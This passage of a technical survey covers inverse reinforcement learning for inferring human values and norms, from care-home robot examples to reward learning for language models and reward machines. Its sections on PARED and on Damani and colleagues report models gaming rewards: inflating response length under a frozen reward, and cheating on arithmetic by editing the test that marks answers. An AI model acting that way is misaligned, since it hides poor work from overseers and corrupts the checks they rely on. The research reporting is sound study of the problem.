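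The groups differed in gender as well as culture. About 48% of the Latino participants were men, compared with 22% of the White participants, and men shared more. The researchers estimated that gender had twice the effect of group. By a rough calculation, the different proportions of men could account for a third to a half of the raw gap in sharing. The gap remained significant after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics. But the agents learned from recordings that weren't adjusted for these differences, so the "Latino" reward partly reflects the higher proportion of men in that group.

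The agents also exaggerate the difference between the two groups. White participants shared onions at more than half the rate of Latino participants, but the ratio for the agent trained on them is only 6% of the way from that of an agent that saw no sharing to that of one that saw only sharing. The ratio for the agent trained on Latino participants is 63% of the way. Because the researchers trained only one reward on each set of recordings, nobody knows whether the difference between 0.43 and 0.45 would hold for another sample of players. Resampling the participants and retraining the agents would help to find out.

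The signs of the learned values are also uncertain. They are scaled so that onions in the pot count as 1, and neither version of the study gives the values before scaling. A value of 0.08 might originally have been slightly negative, which would mean the program inferred that White participants disliked the other chef having an onion. In the donation game, the agent treats the 0.08 as a small reward.

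Little of this changed in the published article, which reports the same average numbers of shared onions and the same values of 0.27 and 0.08 as the preprint. It adds the donation game, the gender breakdown of each group and a long list of limitations, including that participants got a flat fee and lost no money by helping. It also makes more modest claims, and its title has "altruistic cultural values" where the preprint's had "human value systems". It omits the 8% footnote but doesn't contradict it.

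The study supports the claim that IRL can pick up a difference in average behaviour between two sets of human recordings. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, goes further in a University of Washington announcement (2025). Rao expects the approach to scale with more data and suggests that a company could fine-tune a model to a culture before deploying it there. Oliveira and colleagues warn that such a system might also learn a group's prejudices, and suggest filtering what it learns and does. Recordings of behaviour cannot settle whether a common practice is right.

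### One reward per expert

Separate rewards work as long as each robot serves one group. A robot that serves talkative and quiet carers in the same building needs some way to combine what it has learned from them. MORAL, the method that used comparisons to balance rescuing people against time at a fire extinguisher, can do this for several experts. Peschl and colleagues learn one reward from each expert's demonstrations and then a weight for each reward:

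R = w₁ × expert 1's reward + w₂ × expert 2's reward + …

None of the weights can be negative. The program starts by treating every allowed combination of weights as equally likely, then uses a person's comparisons to narrow them down as before.

A visit with a chat scores +2 under the talkative carers' reward and −2 under the quiet carers', and a visit without one scores 0 under both. If the weights are 0.8 for the talkative carers and 0.2 for the quiet ones, the visit with a chat scores 1.2 overall, and the formula for comparisons gives a 77% chance that the person prefers it. With the weights reversed, the chance is 23%. So if the person does prefer the visit with a chat, the odds in favour of the first set of weights over the reversed set go up by a factor of 3.3.

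With equal weights, the two rewards cancel and the chat is worth nothing, just as when the recordings were pooled. MORAL can't resolve the disagreement, but it keeps the disagreement visible so that somebody can decide how to resolve it, instead of leaving the decision to whichever camp supplied more recordings.

Peschl and colleagues tested this in a grid with 12 packages to deliver, 12 people to help, 12 dirty tiles to clean and 8 vases to avoid. An agent had only 50 steps, so it couldn't do everything. One simulated expert helped people and another cleaned tiles, and both avoided the vases. The written reward for deliveries didn't mention vases. The researchers then simulated people with different priorities, using every combination of 1, 2 and 3 for delivering, helping and cleaning. After 25 comparisons, most agents divided their work in nearly the right proportions. Agents that put more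 weight on deliveries broke more vases.

In another test, the researchers left out the delivery reward and simulated a malicious person who always preferred the run with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. Both experts' rewards penalise breaking vases, so any combination of them with positive weights does too. This protects norms that all the experts follow, but only if every learned reward includes them. If one expert had been careless with vases, the malicious person could have shifted the weight to that expert's reward.

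Mistakes in the comparisons matter more. When a tenth of the answers were random, the agents' work matched the intended priorities much less closely. But the program still did slightly better when it chose informative questions and 30% of the answers were random than when it asked random questions and all the answers were correct.

MORAL requires each recording to be labelled with the expert who made it, and Peschl and colleagues doubt that learning a separate reward for every person would be feasible with large amounts of real data. MORAL also relies on one person to make the comparisons. In a care home, that person would decide how much the talkative and quiet carers count, and the method doesn't specify who that should be. The researchers acknowledge that technical methods alone can't determine which values an agent should have.

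### Shared values, different priorities

The talkative and quiet carers may share the values of warmth and privacy but weight them differently. If a chat scores +1 for warmth and −1 for privacy, a carer with weights of 0.8 for warmth and 0.2 for privacy gives it 0.6, and a carer with the weights reversed gives it −0.6.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a method with two steps. It first learns a *grounding*, which defines what each named value means as a reward function that everyone shares. It then learns each person's *value system*, which is one weight per value. The learned reward functions replace the hand-picked features used before.

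One of the article's examples has two routes for a car journey:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway because its gain in sustainability makes up for its loss in efficiency, even though efficiency has the larger weight. The program therefore needs data on how much better one route is on each value. If the data showed only that the city centre was more efficient, the gap could be 0.3 or 3, and with a gap of 3 the driver should go through the centre.

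The program therefore learns what each value means from graded comparisons. For each value, a rater gives a pair of runs a number between 0 and 1. The number comes from Christiano and colleagues' formula for comparing clips, with each run's score on the value in place of a clip's total reward. Comparing the city centre with the motorway gives 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability. The program treats these numbers as exact measures of how much better one run is, rather than as the probability that someone prefers it. Few people could supply such numbers directly, so the researchers suggest asking them to rate each run on a simple scale and converting the ratings. The program then uses maximum entropy IRL to learn the weights from a person's behaviour.

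The researchers tested both stages in two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a high-rise building, choosing among seven actions in 1,200 possible states. The values are professionalism, which favours good firefighting practice, and proximity, which favours saving people even at great risk. In Roadworld, drivers cross a part of Shanghai's road network with 714 segments, and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

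The program learned each value's meaning from 10,000 graded comparisons in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld. Combined with various weights, the learned meanings correctly ranked at least 98.7% of new pairs of runs in Firefighters and all of them in Roadworld. The second stage recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within about 0.002.

Roadworld was harder. The program reproduced every simulated driver's routes, but often with the wrong weights. These are four of the ten drivers, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency:

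| True weights | Learned weights | Pairs of routes ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |

In this simulation, fast roads also tend to save fuel, so the program can't easily distinguish a driver who wants to save time from one who wants to save fuel. The driver in the top row doesn't care about sustainability at all, but anyone reading the learned weights would think the driver did. This error is harmless for predicting routes on these roads, but it would matter if the roads changed so that the fastest route used the most fuel.

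These results are also close to a best case. Every agent was simulated, and the second stage used the exact frequencies of each agent's actions instead of a limited set of recordings. The method assumes that people act on their values first and use other goals only to break ties. It also rules out negative weights, so it can represent indifference to privacy but not opposition to it.

The hardest assumption to meet is that everyone means the same thing by each value. The researchers accept that this may not hold in a multicultural society, where fairness, for example, can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. In a care home, one resident might take privacy to mean having no one else in the room, while another might take it to mean that staff don't discuss their health in the corridor. If the program learned only the first meaning, it would rate privacy as having little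 importance to the second resident.

A companion article on learning the value systems of societies tested a similar method on real data. The method required only data on which option people preferred, not by how much. But the article dealt with one-off choices, and the researchers have not yet tried their approach on real people's sequences of actions.

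## Weighted features for the responses of language models

To apply the method to text, we can treat a whole response as one run through the environment. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The transition function just adds that token to the end of the text. Sun and van der Schaar explain in *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) that a program can therefore always generate new responses and compare them with the demonstrations, even when nobody is available to rate them.

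The features are properties of the whole response, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length, because most of what people care about can't be judged from a single word.

### PARED's eight features

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal present a method called PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations). It describes each response with eight numbers:

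- Helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model scores from 1 to 10. A refusal counts as unhelpful, however wise it is.
- The proportion of the response that belongs to each of five topics, which a statistical program finds from the words used.
- Length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

A *logistic classifier* then learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own responses. It uses the eight features, their squares and the 28 products of two different features, so it has 44 weights. If z is the weighted sum plus a constant, then

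P(demonstration) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

reward = log P(demonstration)

At z = 0 the classifier assigns equal probability to the two kinds of response, and the reward is −0.69. Raising z from 0 to 2 adds 0.57 to the reward, but raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.11. The reward therefore increases most when the model improves the responses that look least like demonstrations.

Unlike the garden's weights, these weights describe how the demonstrations differ from what the model currently writes. A positive weight on length means roughly that the demonstrations are longer than the model's responses when the other features are equal. If the model's responses were much longer, the same demonstrations would lead to a negative weight on length. Once the model matches the demonstrations' averages on all 44 quantities, the best weights are all zero, although the demonstrator's values haven't changed.

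A program can generate several responses and pick the one with the highest reward, which leaves the model unchanged. The program can also use the reward to train the model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for changing too much from the starting model.

### How much PARED helped

The demonstrations came from another language model, GPT-5.1, which wrote 2,000 responses for adults and 2,000 for children. Its instructions were to help adults where it safely could, adding warnings if necessary, and to refuse children's requests when in doubt. A single model learned to respond to both audiences, though each audience had its own classifier.

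The researchers tested two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3-4B. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each trained model's responses against those of its original version on 400 new prompts per audience. It compared every pair of responses in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the researchers counted the pair as a tie and left it out of the win rate.

| Training | Qwen, from the original | Qwen, after fine-tuning | Gemma, from the original | Gemma, after fine-tuning |
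|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | 79.0% | – | 50.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 46.9% | 82.0% | 47.1% | 54.2% |
| Equal weights | 72.4% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 75.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% | 51.7% | 61.8% |

"Fine-tuning" here is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the demonstrations token by token. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward. In this experiment, the preferred response was always the demonstration. "Equal weights" means reinforcement learning on the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

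Fine-tuning gave Qwen a win rate of 79.0%, and adding PARED raised it to 85.8%. The rate rose from 71.9% to 80.1% for adults and from 85.8% to 91.5% for children. PARED used the same demonstrations as the fine-tuning, so the demonstrations contained useful information that the model had not learned by copying them.

Equal weights made the fine-tuned Qwen model worse. One reason may be that, in the hardest cases, they give right and wrong responses the same score. If someone asks for kidnapping instructions, a refusal scores about 2 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness, while full instructions score about 10 and 2, so both average about 6. PARED can learn from the demonstrations which response is right, and it can learn different weights for each audience.

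With Gemma, though, equal weights did much better than PARED. PARED's improvement over fine-tuning came almost entirely from the children's prompts, and PARED made hardly any difference without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning first is not always best, either. On another set of prompts, with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen reached 71.7% with PARED alone, 66.6% with fine-tuning and PARED, and 56.1% with fine-tuning alone.

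Picking the best of 16 responses also helped only a little. The chosen response beat a random one from the same batch 58.2% of the time. The classifier itself was good. Given a demonstration and a model response, it scored the demonstration higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But the 16 candidates all came from one model and were very similar, so none was much better than the others.

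No human wrote the demonstrations or judged the results. The experiments show that PARED can train one model to respond more like another, as judged by a third. The judge may also have favoured a certain style or length. The researchers didn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

### The length shortcut

Length caused the clearest failure. With the fine-tuned Qwen model, the researchers fitted the classifiers once and then froze them. The weights on length were +2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children, and those on squared length were +2.75 and +0.88.

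During training, the average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. With these weights, that growth multiplies the classifier's odds that a response is a demonstration by about 11 for adults and 8 for children. These figures ignore the products of length with other features, which make extra length raise the odds more in a harmless response and less in a helpful one.

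By the end, the classifier scored a demonstration above one of the model's bloated responses only about 8% of the time. The win rate was 58.1%, so training on the frozen reward was worse than stopping after fine-tuning.

The classifier may have had too little to learn from. After fine-tuning, Qwen's responses were so close to the demonstrations that a newly fitted classifier did barely better than guessing, at 52%, but its weights on length were still large. When training started from the original model, whose responses were easier to distinguish from the demonstrations, the frozen reward didn't cause the same runaway growth.

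The fix was to keep refitting the classifier as the model changed. Recent responses and their matching demonstrations received half of the weight in the fitting data, and the original data received the other half. If the model starts to produce overly long responses, those responses stop looking like demonstrations and lose their advantage. With refitting, the average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the model reached the 85.8% in the table. In a direct comparison, it beat the model trained on the frozen reward 84.2% of the time.

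Removing length from the features also worked. In a separate round of judging, the fine-tuned model reached 83.7% with a frozen reward and 84.6% with refitting. A designer who distrusted the large weight on length could therefore have deleted the feature. This is an advantage of named features, but someone still has to recognise which weights are suspicious, and refitting doesn't guarantee that the model won't learn another shortcut.

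### Learning from demonstrations without named features

Most other methods use a neural network in place of a short list of features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews these methods. In a 2024 paper, Sun and van der Schaar warned that a classifier may learn to recognise who wrote a response instead of judging its quality. If GPT-4 writes the demonstrations and a much smaller model writes the other responses, the classifier may tell them apart by verbs or formatting that one model uses more often.

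They solve this by fine-tuning the small model on the demonstrations, then training the classifier to distinguish the model's responses before and after fine-tuning. They don't train the classifier on the demonstrations themselves. Both sets of responses come from nearly the same model, so their differences should mostly reflect what the model learned from the demonstrations.

They used the classifier to select the best of several responses, and compared its selections with those of a reward trained on people's preferences. On prompts that tested harmlessness, the classifier's selections won 42% of comparisons, tied 35% and lost 23%. On prompts that tested helpfulness, they won 32%, tied 30% and lost 38%. So demonstrations alone did about as well as preference data, although GPT-4 was both the demonstrator and the judge.

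Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a classifier with an automatic check:

reward = (1 if the response passes the check, otherwise 0) × P(demonstration)

Two of the three tasks used human demonstrations. In the first, the model had to fix faulty programs. Training raised its success rate from 50% to 65%, and the model kept its changes small, as human programmers do. A model trained on the check alone also fixed more programs, but it tended to rewrite them from scratch.

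The second task was writing stories, where the "check" was whether another model preferred the story to a human one. The win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on that preference alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human ones. When the classifier was given the full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. Giving it short descriptions of plot, style and tone worked better, so the designers still had to choose the classifier's inputs even though it was a neural network.

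The third task was arithmetic, and the model could cheat by editing the test that marked its answer. Another model wrote the demonstrations and cheated in a tenth of them. Models trained on the check alone cheated over 96% of the time, compared with 1% when the classifier was added. The researchers suggest that once cheating became common, the classifier treated it as a sign that a response came from the model being trained. By the same logic, a classifier could push an honest model towards cheating as often as its demonstrators do, though that didn't happen here.

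Other methods assign a reward to every token. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to continue the demonstrator's text, but in use it has to continue its own, so small mistakes can build up. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a term that links each choice to what follows:

loss = λ × (log π(token) + v(text before) − γ v(text after))² − log π(token)

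Here π(token) is the probability the model gives to the demonstrator's next token, and v is the estimated value of the text. The expression in brackets is proportional to the reward the model implicitly assigns to the token. The squared term keeps these rewards from growing too large. Setting λ = 0 leaves only ordinary fine-tuning.

The method slightly improved summarising, translating and solving maths problems, and made responses more varied. In a version that also trained on some of the model's own text, the total reward correlated at 0.64 with a standard score for summaries and at 0.43 with one for translations. The correlation for maths was only 0.17, perhaps because the maths score depends only on the final answer. Rewards extracted from ordinary fine-tuning had correlations close to zero.

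That last result fits poorly with the argument in *Beyond Imitation* (2025) that ordinary fine-tuning already learns a useful reward for each token. But the paper's method measures that reward relative to a baseline, so how the reward is extracted may matter.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies token-level rewards to chains of reasoning, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic that reasons about which of two answers came from the expert. None of these methods produces a short list of weights that a designer can read. *GRACE* produces a readable reward in the form of code, but its tests covered simulated robots, grid worlds and phone tasks, not conversation.

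### Recovering the reward of a trained model

IRL can also treat a trained model as the demonstrator and try to infer what its training rewarded. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Insights from the Inverse* on models whose training reward they knew. They trained two small models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then looked for a reward that scored these models' responses above those of the same models before this training.

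The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The researchers then used them to train new models:

| Reward used in training | Toxic responses, smaller model | Toxic responses, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Recovered from a badly trained model | 16.5% | 23.6% |

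The recovered reward worked about as well as the original, though neither helped the larger model much. A reward recovered from a badly trained model made the smaller model more toxic.

These rewards are weighted sums, but the features are the hundreds of numbers a language model uses internally to represent text. These numbers don't each have a name, so the weights can't be read as PARED's can. The familiar ambiguity also remains, since Joselowitz and colleagues got several rewards from a single training run that classified text about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. They see this as a strength because a developer can choose among the rewards, but the method hasn't determined which one the model was trained on.

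In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) keep a probability distribution over the weights, as in Bayesian IRL, and narrow it with five batches of data. A model trained on the average reward after the first batch avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later batches, the responses made sense, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

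Accuracy alone might not have revealed the danger. In a separate comparison, a reward fitted in one round was correct on about 76% of pairs and one fitted in five rounds on about 75%, although the five-round distribution was far narrower. The reward's uncertainty was more informative than its accuracy. When the researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the uncertainty was higher for an affected response than for a clean one 86–88% of the time, while a toxicity classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing them.

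Both studies recovered a reward from fairly small models that had learned mainly one goal. A commercial chatbot's training combines many goals, and outsiders have no true reward to check a recovered reward against.

### Written values and inferred weights

Developers now also write down the values they want their models to follow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents one such document, the Model Spec, as a public framework for how models should behave. Unlike a list of weights, a document can include reasons and cover situations that nobody has demonstrated. But telling a model to be helpful and avoid harm doesn't settle how much help it should withhold to avoid a small risk. Inferred weights could quantify that trade-off and show whether training has produced the intended one. For example, reviewers could collect responses they agree follow the document, and a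 classifier like PARED's could compare them with the model's own responses. A large positive weight on harmlessness would suggest that the model still takes risks the reviewers wouldn't. This would work only for values that someone can turn into features, and honesty is much harder to score than length.

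## Norms that depend on what happened earlier

A language model's state is the whole text so far, so a reward for its responses can depend on anything earlier in it. But a robot's state is usually just a snapshot of where it is, what it is holding and which doors are open. Many norms depend on facts that a snapshot leaves out. A carer who promised to come back after lunch should come back. A resident who agreed ten minutes ago to be helped with washing has still agreed, though nothing in the room shows it. Taking turns depends on who went last, and taking a scarf out of a shop is fine only after paying for it.

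### Why a Markov reward needs no memory

Suppose the soup robot stands at the same spot in the corridor, in the same state, after two different mornings. Each action open to it has the same possible consequences in both cases, and a Markov reward scores those consequences identically. So whatever is best after one morning is also best after the other. In symbols, the highest value the robot can achieve after action a in state s is

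Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The right-hand side doesn't mention the past. A robot that picks the action with the highest Q* in every state, and breaks ties the same way each time, therefore has an optimal policy that looks only at the current state. A policy with memory can't earn more.

This causes trouble when the demonstrators relied on memory. Arnold and colleagues show this with a three-state example. In a care-home version, a carer alternates between two residents' rooms, which are joined only by a corridor. The right choice in the corridor depends on which room the carer just left, but the state is "in the corridor" either way.

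They conclude that any policy without memory breaks the norm half of the time. That is correct if we compare the robot's choices with the carer's recorded ones. A robot acting on its own can do worse. If it always turns towards room 2, it gets the first trip right and then keeps returning to the room it has just left. If it chooses room 2 with probability x, it also came from room 2 with probability x, so its long-run error rate is

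x² + (1 − x)²

which is never less than one half.

With x = 0.5, the robot spends half its steps in the corridor and a quarter in each room, exactly as the carer does, so comparing feature totals wouldn't reveal the problem.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove a more general result. They describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs, and find tasks of each kind that no Markov reward can express. If the state is only a position on a grid, one such task is "always move in the same direction". Another requires an agent with two states and two actions to take a different action in each state.

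We can see why that second task fails by imagining a resident who needs one tablet a day, in the morning or the evening. The state records only the time of day. Let m be the extra reward for giving the tablet in the morning instead of skipping it, and e the same for the evening. Giving it only in the morning earns m, only in the evening earns e, at both times earns m + e, and never giving it earns 0. For both acceptable routines to be optimal and better than giving no tablet, m and e must be equal and above 0, but then giving two tablets earns the most.

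A designer could avoid this problem by rewarding the morning tablet and penalising the evening one. IRL cannot use this solution if carers give the tablet in the morning on half of the days and in the evening on the other half. A model without memory would give it with probability one half each morning and each evening, so the patient would get a double dose on a quarter of days and no tablet on another quarter.

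Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they found some sets that no Markov reward could express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) finds further limits in tasks that involve attitudes to risk or several objectives.

### A robot that has to remember consent

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested IRL on a norm about consent. A simulated robot should care for a person if, and only if, the person's last signal gave consent. At each step, the person has a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it, and otherwise gives no signal. The state records the current signal, if any, and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, but the researchers deliberately left out the person's current preference.

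In each of 500 trials, a program that knew the norm gave 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. A standard IRL program then learned a reward from them. The resulting policy was wrong on 30% to 70% of steps in every trial, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the person wanted.

However, lack of memory may not be the reason. Because the state includes the robot's own last action, a robot with no memory could obey a signal if there is one and otherwise repeat its last action, and it would never be wrong from the first signal onwards. It could even learn this rule from a Markov reward that gives a point for every action that follows it.

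The feature list is the more likely cause. The IRL program had six features, one for each state, and none for actions. In this simulation, the robot's action changes nothing except the record of whether it gave care. Any reward built from those six features therefore favours the same action in every state, so the robot either always gives care or never does. Both policies are wrong about half the time on average, which fits the reported results.

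A fairer test would remove the last action from the state, or give the robot other jobs so that its last action no longer reveals what the person wants. A robot without memory would then have to guess on the 80% of steps that have no signal, and it would be wrong on about 40% of all steps however good its features were. So the argument about memory holds, even though this experiment doesn't demonstrate it.

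### Could the designer add the missing fact?

The obvious reply is to include the person's current preference in the state. Applying the norm then requires no memory of earlier events, and IRL can learn a positive weight for care with consent and a negative one for care without it. Arnold and colleagues do something similar in the simulated shop they use to show that IRL would copy a shoplifter. Its state includes whether the agent has paid, so even "pay before leaving" is a Markov rule.

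Kasenberg and colleagues accept that this may work in narrow domains. But they argue that neither an agent learning an unfamiliar norm nor its designers can know in advance what to record, because knowing which parts of the past will matter is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm".

That seems too strong. Recording consent doesn't settle whether the robot should act on it, or how much consent matters compared with cold soup. IRL still has to learn both, and it could learn from careless carers that consent hardly matters. Many norms also depend on the same few facts, such as who agreed, who promised and whose turn it is, so a designer can list these facts without knowing every norm. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that their own method also needs a list of morally relevant signals.

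Their answer is more convincing on the details. A designer who adds a single fact called "has consented" must decide, before IRL processes any recordings, whether a resident's consent to help with washing today also covers tomorrow or a different carer, and whether it lapses if the resident falls asleep. The program can't correct a wrong decision.

Recording everything would avoid having to choose what to remember, but Kasenberg and colleagues object that the agent would then never be in the same state twice. Recording only recent events doesn't solve the problem either. In the consent experiment, the last ten steps can contain 59,049 different sequences of signals, and about 11% of the time they contain no signal at all. Remembering just the last signal works better and requires storing only one fact. Language models can handle whole histories because a neural network can treat similar texts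 alike, but it is then hard to tell which parts of the history affect its output.

Arnold and colleagues describe two ways to give an agent the right amount of memory. "Moral grouping" merges histories that make no moral difference, while "moral splitting" separates states that look the same but differ morally. They think both need some process outside IRL.

### Inferring a norm as a formula

One such process infers the norm itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, search for a formula that explains the demonstrations. They use *linear temporal logic*, which adds four operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if":

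- X p: p is true at the next step.
- G p: p is true now and at every later step.
- F p: p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q: p stays true until q becomes true.

The consent norm then becomes

G[(consent given → (X care given) U consent withdrawn) and (consent withdrawn → (not X care given) U consent given)]

The X is there because the state shows care one step after the robot gives it.

A standard procedure converts a formula into an *automaton*, a simple machine that tracks the part of the past the formula depends on. The planner adds the automaton's current state to the robot's state, and the best policy then depends only on this enlarged state. Each candidate formula has its own automaton, so the formula determines what has to be remembered.

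To compare formulas, the program needs to measure how badly a run breaks each one. The *violation cost* is the smallest discounted number of steps that one would have to delete for the rest of the run to satisfy the formula:

violation cost = minimum of the sum of γᵗ over the deleted steps t

Suppose the norm is "the medicine cupboard is always locked", γ is 0.9, and the cupboard is unlocked at steps 2 and 5. The cost is 0.9² + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.81 + 0.59 = 1.40. A pass-or-fail test would treat these two lapses the same as never locking the cupboard.

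A good formula has a much lower violation cost for the demonstrations than for random behaviour. This rules out formulas that are always true, since random behaviour satisfies them just as well. The program also favours short formulas. It searches by *genetic programming*, which starts with 100 formulas, then repeatedly keeps the better ones, swaps parts between them and makes random changes.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried this in two small simulations, with 20 searches for each way of scoring the formulas. In the first, an agent keeps trying to bring about a good state but succeeds only 1% of the time. When the program scored formulas by what happened, it found the correct one, "always good", in only two searches. The other 18 searches ended with a formula that nothing can satisfy. When the program scored formulas by what the agent tried to do, it found the correct one in all 20 searches.

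The second simulation involved a vacuum-cleaning robot with a battery to recharge. The program never recovered the true rule, roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean", but found simpler ones that lead to the same behaviour, such as "the room is always clean". With the scoring based on actions, a search took about nine hours on average, though the simulation had only 77 states. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary reward would work in both simulations, so neither shows that the method can learn a norm that needs memory.

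Kasenberg and colleagues did not run the method on their consent problem either. They say it could find the norm in principle but would take a long time. Instead, they tested whether the method works when there is no norm to find. They gave each cell in a four-by-four grid a random reward and recorded 30 runs of an agent that maximised the total reward. The method searched for formulas about which cells to visit, and a second agent followed the formulas it found. In many of the 50 trials, the second agent earned nearly as much reward as the first.

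They argue that looking for norms is the safer bet, because it loses little if the demonstrator was only maximising a reward, while looking for a Markov reward can miss a norm entirely. The grid supports the first claim, at least for very simple rewards. The three-state example is better evidence for the second claim than the consent experiment.

### Reward machines

A *reward machine* keeps the reward but gives it a memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. The machine has a small number of *nodes*, each standing for a stage of the task. Events move it from one node to another, and each move has a reward. Here is one for the two residents who take turns:

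| Whose turn it is | Event | Reward | Whose turn is next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | Robot enters room 1 | +1 | Room 2 |
| Room 1 | Robot enters room 2 | −1 | Room 1 |
| Room 2 | Robot enters room 2 | +1 | Room 1 |
| Room 2 | Robot enters room 1 | −1 | Room 2 |

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that the reward becomes Markov again if the state includes the current node. With three places and two nodes, the robot plans over six combined states, and the corridor is no longer ambiguous.

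*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) describes a way to learn such machines from an expert's behaviour, without seeing the rewards or the nodes. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. In the corridor, the carer's choice depends on which room came before, so the machine needs at least two nodes. The program collects all such pairs of histories and finds the smallest machine that leads the two histories in each pair to different nodes. A form of IRL then infers the rewards.

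They prove that histories up to a certain length are enough to find a machine that produces the same behaviour as the true one:

sufficient length = number of states × (largest allowed number of nodes)²

For a robot patrolling four rooms in order on a grid of 16 cells, where the machine has four nodes, the limit is 256 steps. In practice, six steps were enough to recover the true machine exactly, apart from the names of the nodes.

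Results were worse for a task with a prohibition. A simulated robot had to stack blocks in two arrangements, one after the other, without passing through a forbidden one. Once it had succeeded or broken the ban, nothing it did could change its reward, so it acted at random either way. Its behaviour therefore didn't distinguish success from breaking the ban, and more than 1,000 machines fitted the data. People's behaviour may be more informative. If a carer apologises after barging in, for example, the program has evidence that barging in and knocking belong at different nodes.

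This method still needs someone to label the states, for example by marking which cells belong to which room. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes that requirement, so it is the most direct answer to the objection about knowing what to record. In one test, a simulated warehouse robot went back and forth between a pick-up point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone of four cells. From histories of up to nine steps, the program inferred which cells mattered and what the robot had to remember. All 12 of its solutions differed from the true reward machine only in names.

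The number of histories grows very quickly with their length, and the patrol task had about 382,000 histories of up to nine steps. An active version of the program therefore queries only pairs of histories on which its candidate machines disagree, ideally pairs that split the candidates evenly. In 29 of 30 trials, it found the right machine by the time the histories were 13 steps long, using only about 10,300 histories.

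These results show that a program can sometimes discover what to remember without being given the norm. But the program had the exact probability of every action after each history, which recordings from a care home could not provide. It also needed a limit on the number of nodes, and the relevant events had to be visible in the state. If a resident withdraws consent by turning away and the robot can't detect it, a reward machine can't track the withdrawal.

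### Networks with memory

Kasenberg and colleagues suggested that a *recurrent neural network*, which updates an internal summary at every step, might also supply the missing memory. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use one to learn several rewards from the same recordings. Each reward represents an intention and is itself Markov. The network reads the history and estimates which intention is active:

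P(intention k at this step) ∝ network's probability for k × probability of the observed action under reward k

The program alternates between calculating these probabilities, retraining the network and refitting the rewards. Earlier methods either switched between intentions without long-term memory or added a fixed number of past steps to the state. In a maze with 127 positions, even a two-step history gives 16,129 states.

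In the first test, a simulated agent headed for a goal but became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. The network's estimates tracked this hidden build-up of frustration. The method predicted new runs better than the other methods did, though only slightly better than switching without long-term memory. A method with a single fixed reward came closer to the true values for the goal-seeking part, with an average error of 2.06 compared with 2.40.

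The second test used recordings of ten thirsty mice in the 127-position maze, where water was available at most once every 90 seconds. The program found three intentions, which the researchers identified as seeking water, going home and exploring. It typically assigned a probability of about 52% to a mouse's actual next move, compared with 48% for a method that used a fixed window of history. In a third test, it divided recordings of people operating a robot arm into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling.

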